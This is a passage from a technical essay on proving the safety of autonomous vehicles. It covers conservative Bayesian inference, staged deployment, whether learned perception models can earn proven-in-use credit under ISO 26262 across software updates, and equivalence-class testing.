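The crash record reveals at most the product of the detector's miss rate and the rate at which the other safeguards then fail. Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes amount to one per 39 million miles. Some of them may have had nothing to do with perception, but suppose for illustration that missed detections caused all seven and that the cars have to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles. Then about one encounter in 39,000 ends in an injury crash. This could mean that the detector misses one pedestrian in 100 and the other safeguards fail once in 390 times. It could equally mean that the detector misses one in 10,000 and the safeguards fail about once in four. If the maker put the detector in a cheaper car with no lidar, it would miss 100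 times as many pedestrians in the first case as in the second.

To find the component's own rate, engineers have to log each of its decisions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a log for a safety monitor that either accepts the car's planned movement or intervenes. Each entry holds the software version, the inputs, the driving conditions and the decision. Analysts then use later recordings to work out what the right decision would have been. This is harder when the monitor intervened, because a safe outcome after braking does not show that braking was necessary. The analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, so their answer depends on a simulation.

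In Salako and Muhammad's worked example, the log holds 50,000 decisions in one narrow set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. Many real logs would record only the total of four wrong decisions. They find that even an assessor who tries to be cautious with such coarse data may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A combined error rate would be of limited use for an emergency brake anyway, because the two kinds of error lead to different accidents.

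Engineers can also sort a log of individual decisions by driving situation. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating the failure probability separately for each situation, partly because total mileage is an impractical way to show that catastrophes are rare. Separate estimates keep a million easy daytime decisions from hiding a poor result at dusk, but each situation needs enough data of its own.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

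By Littlewood and Strigini's argument, the only option left is to combine the driving record with what engineers knew beforehand. Ordinary Bayesian inference does this, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the driving starts. Nobody has grounds for that much detail, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient curve. When failures are few or absent, the shape of that curve can largely determine the result.

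Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the 2019 paper and use the same example. The assessor states only three things:

- an engineering goal ε, the death rate that the developers aimed for. In the example it is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundred times better than human drivers;
- a probability θ that the car already meets this goal, for instance 90 per cent;
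- a floor that no car can beat because tyres burst and engines fail, here 10⁻¹⁵ per mile.

Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim, which here is that the car is no worse than human drivers, at p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

For a record without deaths, Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has just two points. It puts the whole 90 per cent at the goal ε, because among cars that meet the goal, the one that barely meets it is the least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the other 10 per cent just above p. A car there is slightly too dangerous, but its clean record looks almost the same as an acceptable car's, so ruling it out takes the most driving.

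The assessor now compares how well the two points explain the record. A car with rate x survives n miles without a death with a probability of about e^(−xn). Bayes' theorem then gives the odds that the claim is true:

odds after n miles = θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

If θ is 90 per cent, the odds start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 2.11. The natural logarithm of 2.11 is 0.747, and dividing this by p − ε gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's distance.

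An assessor who gives the car only a 10 per cent chance of meeting the goal starts at odds of 1 to 9. Reaching 95 per cent means multiplying those odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles of safe driving. With a prior of 50 per cent, the formula gives 273 million miles, very close to the classical result. But only the Bayesian 95 per cent is a probability that this particular car meets the goal.

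However far the cars drive, the method never supports a claim of a rate lower than the engineering goal, ε. The assessor hasn't specified how likely rates below ε are, so the worst prior always puts the good cars at exactly ε. A worst prior is also conservative only for the question it was derived to answer. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for the average death rate gives over-optimistic answers when used to calculate confidence in a limit on that rate.

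### What one death does to the calculation

A fatal crash greatly increases the number of miles required. If one person has died and the maker wants to show a death rate below 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, a little over a third of the human rate, it needs 1.15 billion miles when the assessor treats every rate as equally likely beforehand. Conservative inference with 90 per cent prior confidence requires 3.9 billion. To show that the car is 20 per cent better than human drivers after 43 deaths, conservative inference requires 79 billion miles, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of five billion.

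This happens because the most pessimistic prior changes once someone has died. It now places the good cars at the floor of 10⁻¹⁵. A car that safe would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence against the car being that safe. The floor made no difference while the record was clean, but now raising it to 10⁻¹² would reduce the 3.9 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. An assessor can avoid some of this pessimism by justifying a more detailed prior, but that takes more evidence.

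### Where does the initial confidence come from?

A prior confidence of 90 per cent replaces 200 million miles of driving, so it needs good support. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, later proved free of dangerous faults. This is a reasonable basis for confidence in simple conventional software. They see no equivalent for the learned parts of a car, and they rest most of their case on separate safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop.

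Bishop and colleagues are more doubtful about such monitors in road traffic, because some dangers are hard to detect and a passenger car that stopped whenever there was doubt would be useless. They also note that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the system it watches. A monitor that catches most of one detector's errors may catch few of another's if the second detector's errors happen in conditions where the monitor also works poorly.

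Testing is also pointless if the assessor's initial confidence in the car is too low, because favourable results eventually reduce it further. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows this by dropping the assumption that each mile or demand is independent of the last. A car that drives into fog, for example, may make several mistakes in succession. An assessor who allows for such clusters has to consider that a clean run may only mean the car has not met one yet. In some cases, a record with no failures even gives less confidence than one with a few.

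The method is quite practical for less extreme targets. If the goal is one failure in 10,000 miles, the claim is one in 1,000, and prior confidence is 90 per cent, the method requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 for the classical method. Such targets may suit a single component backed by other safeguards, or a slow vehicle on a private site.

### Why falling disengagement rates don't prove safety

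Deaths are too rare to reveal a trend. Disengagements, when a test car hands control to its human safety driver or the driver takes over, are far more common, and they have become rarer as the cars have improved. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. They found the forecasts useful for planning tests, provided that engineers checked past forecasts against results and corrected for the errors, but they did not think anyone should use the forecasts to decide whether a car is safe.

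One objection to counting disengagements is that the count depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver takes over when there is no danger, and an inattentive one misses a hazard that passes without harm. As the car gets better, a driver who hasn't needed to intervene for weeks is likely to trust it more and watch the road less, so the count can fall while some dangerous situations go unnoticed. A company judged by its disengagements also has a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

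The other objection would apply even to perfect data. A downward trend over many software updates does not mean that every update was an improvement, and the latest version, which is the one on the road, may have broken the trend. A model fitted to the earlier data would not reveal this until a failure occurred sooner than expected. Zhao and colleagues say that an extrapolation would need evidence that each update makes the car safer, and that nobody has yet found a way to provide it. They see a possible role for growth models as a source of prior beliefs, if the models' predictions made with 99 per cent confidence have proved right about 99 per cent of the time.

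### Deploying in stages

Bishop and colleagues make the problem easier by predicting safety over a shorter period. An authority deciding whether 50 cars may operate for another six months needs to know the probability that they will get through those months without an accident caused by their self-driving functions, not their lifetime accident rate. If they do, that record becomes evidence for allowing a longer period or a larger fleet.

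In the simplest version, the assessor states one prior belief: the probability P₀ that the system has no dangerous design fault at all. If it has none, it will never cause such an accident. If it has one, the method again assumes the worst failure rate. A high rate would probably have shown itself already, and a very low one is unlikely to cause harm soon, so the worst case lies in between. Let u be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past period, and let the next period be k times as long. The probability of an accident in it is

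(1 − P₀) × u × (1 − uᵏ) / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × u)

With P₀ at 92 per cent and k at 5, this is highest when u is about 0.7, and even then it stays just under 5 per cent. A system with that initial belief and a clean year behind it therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of five more clean years, if the fleet stays the same size. Bishop and colleagues call the period that the evidence supports the "confidence horizon". Their calculations give the initial belief needed for different horizons:

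| Next period compared with the past | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times as long | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 times | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| As long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The initial belief has to be almost as strong as the final confidence when the horizon is long, which is Littlewood and Strigini's limit again, but it can be much weaker when the horizon is short. Someone who thinks the system has only an even chance of being free of dangerous faults can still have 95 per cent confidence that the next step will be safe, if that step is one-fifth as long as the safe driving so far.

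A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. Bishop and colleagues consider five vehicles that run for two years without an accident in a restricted environment, such as a mine. This makes 120 vehicle-months and, with k at 5, supports another 600. The original five would take ten years to complete those 600 vehicle-months, but if the maker adds ten vehicles every month, the fleet will complete them in about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that extends the horizon to 15 months. In every case, further accident-free operation extends the horizon, so the maker can use the calculation to decide how fast to expand the fleet.

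It is implausible that cars on public roads are perfect, since their control functions are complex and depend heavily on machine learning. Bishop and colleagues therefore replace the belief in perfection with a belief that the accident rate is below some small limit. In their example, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the rate is no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90 per cent confidence in each step, which gives a k of 3. One test car that drives for a month without an accident justifies three cars for the next month, and later nine. After three months the fleet has covered 13 vehicle-months and can run for about four more months at the same size.

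This works only while the limit itself contributes almost nothing to the risk, which in the example means about 100 vehicle-months. Beyond that, the maker has to justify a lower limit with other evidence, such as simulation or further verification. Without such evidence, if the assessor starts with a limit of one failure in 1,000 trips, the forecast will stay pessimistic and still use that rate after a billion trips without a failure.

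Staging also doesn't remove the risk to other people on the road. With an initial belief of 92 per cent, there is an 8 per cent chance that the vehicles have a dangerous fault, which will cause an accident if they stay in service long enough. The maker benefits from staging because fewer vehicles are likely to be on the road when that happens, and because it can stop at any stage if other evidence suggests the design is unsafe.

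The method also cannot continue after an accident, because a single one reduces the belief in a fault-free system to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is right in the early months, when an accident would be a strong warning, but it becomes unreasonable later. A car that causes on average one serious accident per 100 million kilometres has about a 10 per cent chance of causing one in the first 10 million and an even chance by 70 million. After many times that distance, there are enough accidents for ordinary statistics. Waymo has reached that stage for injuries. For fatal crashes it is still between these two stages, because only about three deaths would be expected at the human benchmark rate over the distance it has driven.

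## Does the service record of a learned model meet the conditions?

Combining Waymo's miles from many software versions and several cities is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but not for giving one component proven-in-use credit. For that credit, the miles must come from a single product in an environment like that of its next use, and any failures must have been noticed and recorded.

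### Is it still the same product?

When programmers change ordinary software, they can often show that the change affects only one module, so the evidence about the other modules stays valid. Retraining a network can alter every weight in it. Suppose a maker retrains its pedestrian detector because it misses people carrying umbrellas. The new version may detect them but start to miss someone else, such as a child in a costume, and no engineer can rule this out by reading the weights. For this reason, Morikawa and Matsubara would revalidate the whole system, and the count of hours in a proven-in-use argument starts again from zero.

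The comparison of five safety concepts gives each concept a rough score on four criteria, from 0 (no cost or difficulty) to 3 (a great deal), so a lower total is better.

| Safety concept | Work in new development | Extra hardware | Difficulty | Work after retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety monitor | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Three or more different networks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
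| Assessment of the training process | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Measurement of the dangerous failure rate | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Proven in use | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Proven in use ties for the best total, and Morikawa and Matsubara call it the cheapest and easiest of the five methods. But its score of 3 for work after retraining means that "relearning is not allowed", which extra work can't overcome. The total therefore makes the method look better than it is for any maker who plans to retrain. If a maker will never retrain, that criterion doesn't matter, and proven in use has the best total on its own, with 2 points against 3 for measuring the failure rate.

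For a proven-in-use argument, the software's binary file and the processor must stay unchanged throughout a long period of use, which under IEC 61508 means a year or more. Morikawa and Matsubara warn that this would prevent makers from improving their models quickly. They prefer to assess the training process and measure the failure rate, because a maker can repeat both after retraining without waiting for another long service period.

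Driving software now changes much faster than a proven-in-use argument allows. In November 2026, Tesla began to release version 15 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives the car while a human watches the road. It was the first major version since October 2025, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), and Tesla said it upgraded every part of the driving network. A single "end-to-end" model turns camera images into driving decisions, so there may be no separate pedestrian detector with its own service record. Tesla also issues smaller releases between major versions, and the last build on customer cars before version 15 was 14.3.13, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*.

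Robotaxi companies have routinely updated their driving software for years. Cruise's *December 2022 Software Release* (2022) describes a routine release that changed how the company's driverless cars planned their movements, predicted what cyclists would do and tracked trams. Waymo (2023) wrote that a single update could solve a problem that had been difficult only a couple of weeks earlier. Its example was very heavy fog in San Francisco, which a version released shortly afterwards could handle in tests.

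Safety defects can force even faster changes. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, and all 3,791 affected vehicles had an interim software update by that date, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Regulators estimated that 100 per cent of the vehicles had the defect, as expected of a systematic software fault. The update was the right response, but it also ended the earlier version's service period.

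Even a moderate pace of software changes can leave each version with too few hours of service. Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If the company changed its software once a month, each version would collect about 17 million miles, or 680,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. ISO 26262 requires 12 million incident-free hours for the lowest level, ASIL A.

Waymo repeats its readiness analysis instead of relying on the old service record alone. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the company does this, using twelve acceptance criteria, before it makes safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicle platforms. Part of the evidence comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run a candidate release through a set of simulated conflicts and combine the results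 for collisions and serious injuries. These tests are much quicker than a new service period, but they cover only the conflicts that someone has included.

A maker might also argue that the network can change without affecting the car's safety. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a conventional safety subsystem stays the same, the accident rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant while engineers update the network. They call this only a first approximation, because the subsystem may catch fewer of the new network's errors. The argument also supports credit only for the car or the subsystem, not for the pedestrian detector.

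### Is it still the same environment?

A network with frozen weights can still become less safe when the city, camera or season changes, much as the Ariane 4 software did on a new flight path.

An environment in this sense includes how often each situation occurs as well as which situations are possible. Two cities may both have rain, children and parked vans, but if children step out from behind vans ten times as often in the second city, a record from the first will understate the risk in the second.

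Insurers have to deal with this when a robotaxi company enters a new city and wants cover. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, approaches it with credibility theory, the actuarial method for deciding how far to trust a small record. The estimate for a city is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the rate for all cities together

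The weight Z lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the amount of data from the city. Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so every city's estimate depended more on the pooled data than on the city's own record.

These were crashes of all kinds. Deaths and serious injuries are far rarer, so they would give even lower weights. Jang also treats every software release as a sudden change in the risk, and allows for the possibility that a version does well in one city and badly in another. Software trained mostly on Phoenix streets might perform poorly at San Francisco's denser junctions.

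An insurer could do better by giving the most weight to data from cities that resemble the new one. Distance is a poor guide to resemblance. In Jang's example, downtown Phoenix has more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. Jang trained a small network to judge similarity from road layouts, population, land use and past crashes of human drivers. A power analysis suggested that the benefit would become detectable only with data from about twelve cities with robotaxis, and the data covered four. Places that are similar for human drivers may also differ for a camera. Two districts with the same crash rate could differ in street lighting or winter clothing, which might affect the network that processes the camera images much more than it affects people.

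### How much of the old evidence survives?

Starting again from zero after every change seems wasteful if the new version or city is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case. The assessor still states a belief θ that the old version meets its engineering goal ε, and adds a belief φ that the new version is no worse than the old. Suppose the old version has driven A miles without a death and the new one B miles. The odds that the new version's death rate is below the limit p are then at least

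(θ + φ − 1) × e^(−ε(A + B)) / [(1 − θ) × e^(−p(A + B)) + (1 − φ) × e^(−pB)]

This expression omits the floor on the death rate, which makes almost no difference here. The numerator represents the case in which both versions just meet the goal. The first term in the denominator represents the case in which both versions are slightly too dangerous, and clean miles by either version count against it. The last term represents the case in which the old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly too dangerous. The old version's clean miles can't count against this case, however many there are, because an almost perfect version would have produced the same record.

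In the running example, 69 million clean miles and a belief of 90 per cent gave 95 per cent confidence that the car was no worse than human drivers. If the maker then updates the software, the further distance depends heavily on φ:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

If the assessor has even one per cent of doubt that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version must drive more than a quarter of the original distance. If the assessor is 80 per cent confident, it must drive over twice as far as the old version did. Extra driving with the old version would hardly reduce this requirement, which by the formula never falls below about 160 million miles.

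Zhao and colleagues attribute this apparent paradox to different starting beliefs. The assessor starts with 90 per cent confidence that the old version meets a very strict goal, but has only the weaker claim that the new version is no worse than the old one. With equally good independent evidence about the new version, an assessor could assess it afresh and would need only 69 million miles.

A very long clean record with the old version can even increase the driving that the new version needs. A car that only just meets the goal would be unlikely to produce such a record, so an almost perfect old version becomes the better explanation. But under that explanation, the new version is too dangerous. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. With φ at 99 per cent, the new version needs no driving of its own over a range of old mileage that starts at about 93 million miles,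 but above that range the requirement returns.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, developed a related method for a system that stays the same while its environment changes. In their example, a car has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They object to the usual practice of either reusing all the old evidence or discarding it. Their unit is a scenario, a short sequence of events on the road, and the assessor has three beliefs:

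- With 80 per cent confidence, the probability of failure per scenario in winter is no more than 1 in 10,000.
- The same holds for summer, also with 80 per cent confidence.
- With 90 per cent confidence, summer is no worse than winter.

The claim is that the car fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is 0.844 with no winter record and 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter driving adds little, because the assessor's initial beliefs limit how far it can raise confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Their short paper omits the proof and refers to earlier work for a similar one, so these numbers are best taken as an illustration.

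The argument relies heavily on the belief that summer is no worse than winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support this belief by comparing how common adverse scenarios are, which is 14 per cent in winter and 9 per cent in summer. This is good evidence if engineers know which scenarios are adverse for the network. If the car fails once in 1,000 adverse scenarios and once in 100,000 others, the overall failure rate is about 15 in 100,000 in winter and 10 in 100,000 in summer, as expected. But suppose that something nobody had thought of, such as the pattern of leaf shadows on a pavement, also occurs in one summer scenario in 100 and makes the network fail in one in 100 of those. The summer rate then rises to about 20 in 100,000, a third higher than in winter, and engineers could not have predicted this from weather statistics.

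The same difficulty is greater for software, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work. To justify a φ of 99 per cent, a maker would need good evidence that retraining had made nothing important worse. Tests on known cases help, but the main concern is unknown ones. Even known failures can persist. Waymo recalled 3,871 taxis in June 2026 because they could drive into closed construction zones on freeways, after at least 13 incidents in Phoenix and San Francisco (Motor1, *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, and closed freeway lanes were again among the reasons (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

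### Which failures does nobody see?

Most failures to detect a pedestrian cause no incident, so they are unlikely to be included in the incident count. If the detector overlooks a woman on the pavement and she stays there, the car simply drives past. If she steps into the road and the driver brakes in time, the driver may not realise that the emergency brake would have failed.

Tesla's collision rate for Full Self-Driving measures the software and an attentive human together. The company counted one major collision per 6.0 million miles with the system engaged over 12 months, compared with its figure of one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Nobody has audited these numbers independently. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* explains that a crash counts against the software if the software was active within the five seconds before impact, which includes crashes where the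 driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. But when a driver takes over early enough to avoid a collision, the miles stay in the record and the failure isn't counted. Tesla also claims that version 15 improved the rate of "critical interventions" by a factor of 25, which might reveal some of these uncounted failures, but it hasn't defined the term or said what it is comparing with.

One remedy is silent running, often called shadow mode. The maker installs the detector in a car that a human drives and connects it to the camera but not to the brakes. The car stores the detector's output for every picture, and analysts later compare it with the rest of the recording. If a man is plainly visible at 10 metres, they can check whether the detector had found him at 40. The check also works for people on the pavement, so it provides far more evidence about misses than accidents do.

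Salako and Muhammad cite a large American field trial of safety warnings in connected vehicles as a precedent for this kind of recording and labelling. The cars recorded video along with sensor data ten times a second, and analysts sorted the results into correct warnings, false warnings, missed warnings and cases where the system correctly gave no warning.

One weakness of silent running is that the human driver determines which situations the detector is tested in. A careful driver slows down near a school, so the camera seldom records a child from a fast-approaching car, but the software may approach fast when it controls the speed. Another weakness is that the recordings have to be labeled. If a second network labels them, any pedestrian whom both networks miss will go unnoticed. Human labelers are more independent, but they are slow and expensive.

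The other remedy is counterfactual simulation, in which engineers reconstruct what would have happened without an intervention. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes its use after a human operator took control of a test car. The engineers start from the recorded positions of everyone nearby, let the software continue driving in the simulator, and see whether it would have hit anyone. This reveals some of the failures that the operator's correction hid, but not those the operator never noticed, because there was no takeover to prompt a simulation.

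The outcome also depends on assumptions about how other people would have reacted, such as whether a pedestrian would have jumped back if the car had kept going. Once the simulated car leaves the real car's path, the recorded images also no longer show what its camera would have captured. The simulator must either generate new images, which may differ from real ones in ways that affect the network's output, or assume that the detector locates everyone correctly, which removes the failure that the engineers want to study.

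Engineers can check a simulator against reality to some extent. Waymo compared simulated and test-track results for the same software before every start of driverless operation in a new domain, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*. This builds confidence in the simulator for the situations staged on the track. Salako and Muhammad accept that a reconstruction may not be definitive, but their statistics assume that every label is correct.

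### Why does the type of failure matter?

Even a complete count of failures can be misleading if it doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms. The safety monitor in Salako and Muhammad's study has unknown probabilities P of a false alarm and Q of a missed danger, and the assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that P + Q is below some limit.

The assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the sum is no more than 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision and assumes that neither kind of error can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. If the record is clean, the required number of decisions is the same whether or not the log could have distinguished the two kinds.

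Suppose the monitor makes one error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to return to 95 per cent confidence in the same limit. An assessor who also knows which kind of error it was needs about 10¹³. At ten decisions a second, these take 280,000 hours and 280 million hours respectively. The fleet of 1,000 robotaxis described earlier would need about three weeks for the first and over 60 years for the second.

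More information makes the task harder because conservative inference uses the least favourable beliefs that fit what the assessor has stated. Suppose the error was a false alarm. Someone might have believed beforehand that a good monitor almost never raises false alarms and that nearly all its rare errors are misses. Given that belief, a false alarm is strong evidence that this monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who knows only that there was one error can't draw that conclusion, because the error could have been a miss, which would be less surprising from a good monitor.

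The outcome is even more extreme if the assessor sets a minimum for the two probabilities together but not for each one. A good monitor might then be incapable of false alarms. If so, a single false alarm would prove that this monitor isn't good, and no amount of clean operation could restore confidence in it.

The cautious method is therefore cautious only about the evidence it is given. If the log omits the types of error, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. For two errors, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. Using the lowest protects the assessor from overconfidence but may leave very little confidence, so a maker has a good reason to record the types.

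The thousandfold gap arguably depends on beliefs that few engineers would hold, because the assumptions allow one kind of error to be 100,000 times rarer than the other. Evidence from similar monitors could rule out such beliefs and narrow the gap. Salako and Muhammad also describe their targets as illustrative and don't derive them from an ASIL or convert them into accidents per hour. The study shows that the missing detail can matter enormously, but it doesn't show how much it matters for a particular pedestrian detector.

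Errors in such a log also cluster, because a detector that misses a person in one picture will probably miss the same person in the next, a tenth of a second later. When Salako and Muhammad let each result depend on the previous one, confidence first rose with the number of correct decisions and then fell towards zero, as it had in earlier work by Salako and Zhao.

### What would it cost to meet the conditions?

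A maker could try to meet every condition by freezing the network, the camera and the processor, restricting the car to a fixed set of roads and driving conditions, and keeping a full, labelled log. A learned component could in principle pass such a test. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant updates or changes of environment, and a freeze makes that period long enough.

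Tesla has already come close to a freeze by accident. Its cars with the older Hardware 3 computer stayed on version 12.6 of the driving software from early 2025 until June 2026, while newer cars received later versions (Asianet Newsable, *TSLA Stock Rises Premarket*). If a million of the Hardware 3 cars each drove the usual 396 hours a year, their total was over 500 million hours. This would exceed the 400 million that ISO 26262 requires for provisional credit at ASIL D, assuming that the software was active throughout, had no smaller updates and caused no incidents. But humans supervised it, so the record would omit most of the failures they corrected.

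The owners also went without improvements. When the update arrived, Tesla said its main benefit was "significantly improved safety" and listed better handling of pedestrians, traffic lights and cars cutting in, as well as fewer unnecessary slowdowns. If Tesla is right, freezing the software for so long made those cars less safe than they could have been.

Replacing a model that meets its target would improve safety very little. A component exactly at the ASIL D limit causes about one incident in the 1.2 billion hours of the service period, so even a perfect replacement would prevent only one. A much less safe model would cause incidents earlier, and the maker would have to abandon the proven-in-use argument. The danger is that a model has a serious defect but drivers keep correcting its errors, so the record looks clean and the maker keeps the model in service.

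Once a defect comes to light, the maker usually has to choose between repairing the model and keeping its service record. After the flood in April, Waymo could hardly have left its software unchanged to preserve its accumulated hours. Sometimes a maker can instead restrict where the car drives, as Waymo did when it kept its taxis off freeways while it worked on the construction-zone problem. A maker with a frozen model could do the same without changing the weights, and keep the part of its record that comes from the remaining roads. But it would gradually lose parts of its market. The method also only works for defects that follow a boundary the car can recognise, such as the entrance to a freeway, so it can't help with a kind of pedestrian the model misses.

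Full logging is also expensive. A thousand robotaxis that each drive 12 hours a day and make ten decisions a second produce 432 million decisions daily. Nobody can inspect them all, so the maker must rely on samples, which may contain none of the rare misses, or on automatic labelling, which may miss the same objects as the detector.

The makers that can most easily keep such logs will struggle to collect enough hours. A robotaxi company can store all its cars' sensor data, but it has only a few thousand cars and strong reasons to keep changing the software. A supplier of emergency-braking cameras can collect the hours from millions of cars, but the drivers of those cars brake for most of the pedestrians the detector misses, and the supplier will not learn of these misses unless the cars store and upload the pictures.

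## Why does equivalence-class testing work for ordinary software?

Equivalence-class testing needs no service record. Engineers choose the inputs, so a maker can repeat the tests after every software update instead of waiting for the cars to collect new hours. But the maker needs a good reason to believe that a few inputs can represent all the others. Briand (2011) explains in his lecture notes that the method is motivated by testers who would like a sense of complete testing while avoiding redundant tests.

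### A speed limiter with three ranges

Suppose a car's speed limiter is a small program that reads the speed as a whole number from 0 to 250 km/h and sets the engine power. Its specification has three rules, and engineers treat the range each rule covers as an equivalence class.

| Speed (km/h) | Engine power | Inputs in the class | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 119 | full | 120 | 60 |
| 120 to 130 | half | 11 | 125 |
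| 131 to 250 | none | 120 | 200 |

Testers run the function on one input from each of the three classes and compare the results with the specification. If all three results are right, they assume that the results for the other 248 inputs would be too.

Eclipse S-CORE's *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, a guide from an open-source project for car software, describes the procedure in four steps. Engineers list the input variables, divide each variable's values into classes, choose one value from each class, and build test cases from these values. They also form classes of invalid inputs, so tests of the limiter might include −10 and 300 to see how it responds to a broken sensor.

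When a program has several inputs, their classes multiply. *Requirements-based Test Generation for Functional Testing* (Wong, 2012) divides two inputs into three ranges each, which gives nine combined classes. Ten such inputs would give 59,049. Engineers can avoid testing most combinations by varying one input at a time and holding the others at ordinary values, but they may then miss a fault that appears only when two inputs are unusual at once.

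The three tests of the limiter can also miss a simple mistake. Suppose the programmer wrote "less than 130" instead of the specified "up to and including 130". At exactly 130 km/h the limiter cuts the power completely instead of halving it, but the inputs 60, 125 and 200 still give the right results. These tests even execute every branch of the faulty program. Büchner warns in *Are your test cases good enough?* that a set of tests can reach 100 per cent code coverage and still overlook defects.

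Engineers therefore add boundary values, because errors tend to cluster at the edges of a range. *Boundary value analysis*, a page from a test tool's manual, recommends four for each class: the lowest and highest values in it and the nearest value outside at each end. For the middle class these are 119, 120, 130 and 131, and the test at 130 reveals the mistake. Eclipse S-CORE recommends the minimum, the maximum, the values just inside them and one ordinary value, but for the range of an input variable rather than for each class. An engineer who applied this only to the full range of speeds would test 0, 1, 249, 250 and, say, 125, and would miss the mistake, so the boundaries between classes need tests too.

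### Where does ISO 26262 recommend the method?

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, grades each method for each ASIL. According to Salay and Czarnecki, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended, and "o" means the standard makes no recommendation for or against.

Equivalence classes appear among the methods for deriving test cases at three stages: tests of single software units, tests of units as engineers join them together, and tests of the complete embedded software. Ansys, which makes engineering software, reproduces the grades for ASIL D in its handbook *ISO26262* (2022). Equivalence classes, boundary values and requirements analysis have "++" at all three stages. Error guessing, in which testers use experience to choose inputs likely to cause trouble, has "+" for units and integration and "++" for the complete software.

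Embitel, an engineering-services company, describes the analysis of equivalence classes as strongly recommended from ASIL B upwards, which leaves only ASIL A with a weaker grade. The strong recommendation would therefore cover an emergency brake rated ASIL B, C or D.

### Why can one input stand for a class?

DO-178C, the software standard for civil aviation, similarly defines an equivalence class as a part of a program's possible inputs in which testing one representative value is equivalent to testing the others. The definition doesn't include a method for finding such a class. Cantone (2020) tries to provide one using basic algebra in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a report from the US Naval Air Warfare Center.

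To divide all inputs into classes that do not overlap, engineers need a relation with three properties. Every input must be related to itself. If a is related to b, then b must be related to a. If a is related to b and b to c, then a must be related to c. Closeness lacks the last property. If two numbers count as close when they differ by at most 2, then 3 is close to 5 and 5 is close to 7, but 3 is not close to 7. A vague judgement that some inputs are similar is therefore not enough to define equivalence classes.

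Cantone proposes that two inputs are equivalent if they send the program along the same path through its code. This relation has all three properties. In the limiter, speeds of 40 and 60 pass through the same comparisons and reach the same instruction, so it seems reasonable to test only one of them.

Eclipse S-CORE's guide starts from the specification instead. If one rule covers a range of inputs, testers assume, without looking at the code, that the program treats those inputs alike. But the program may not follow the rule, as the mistake at 130 shows.

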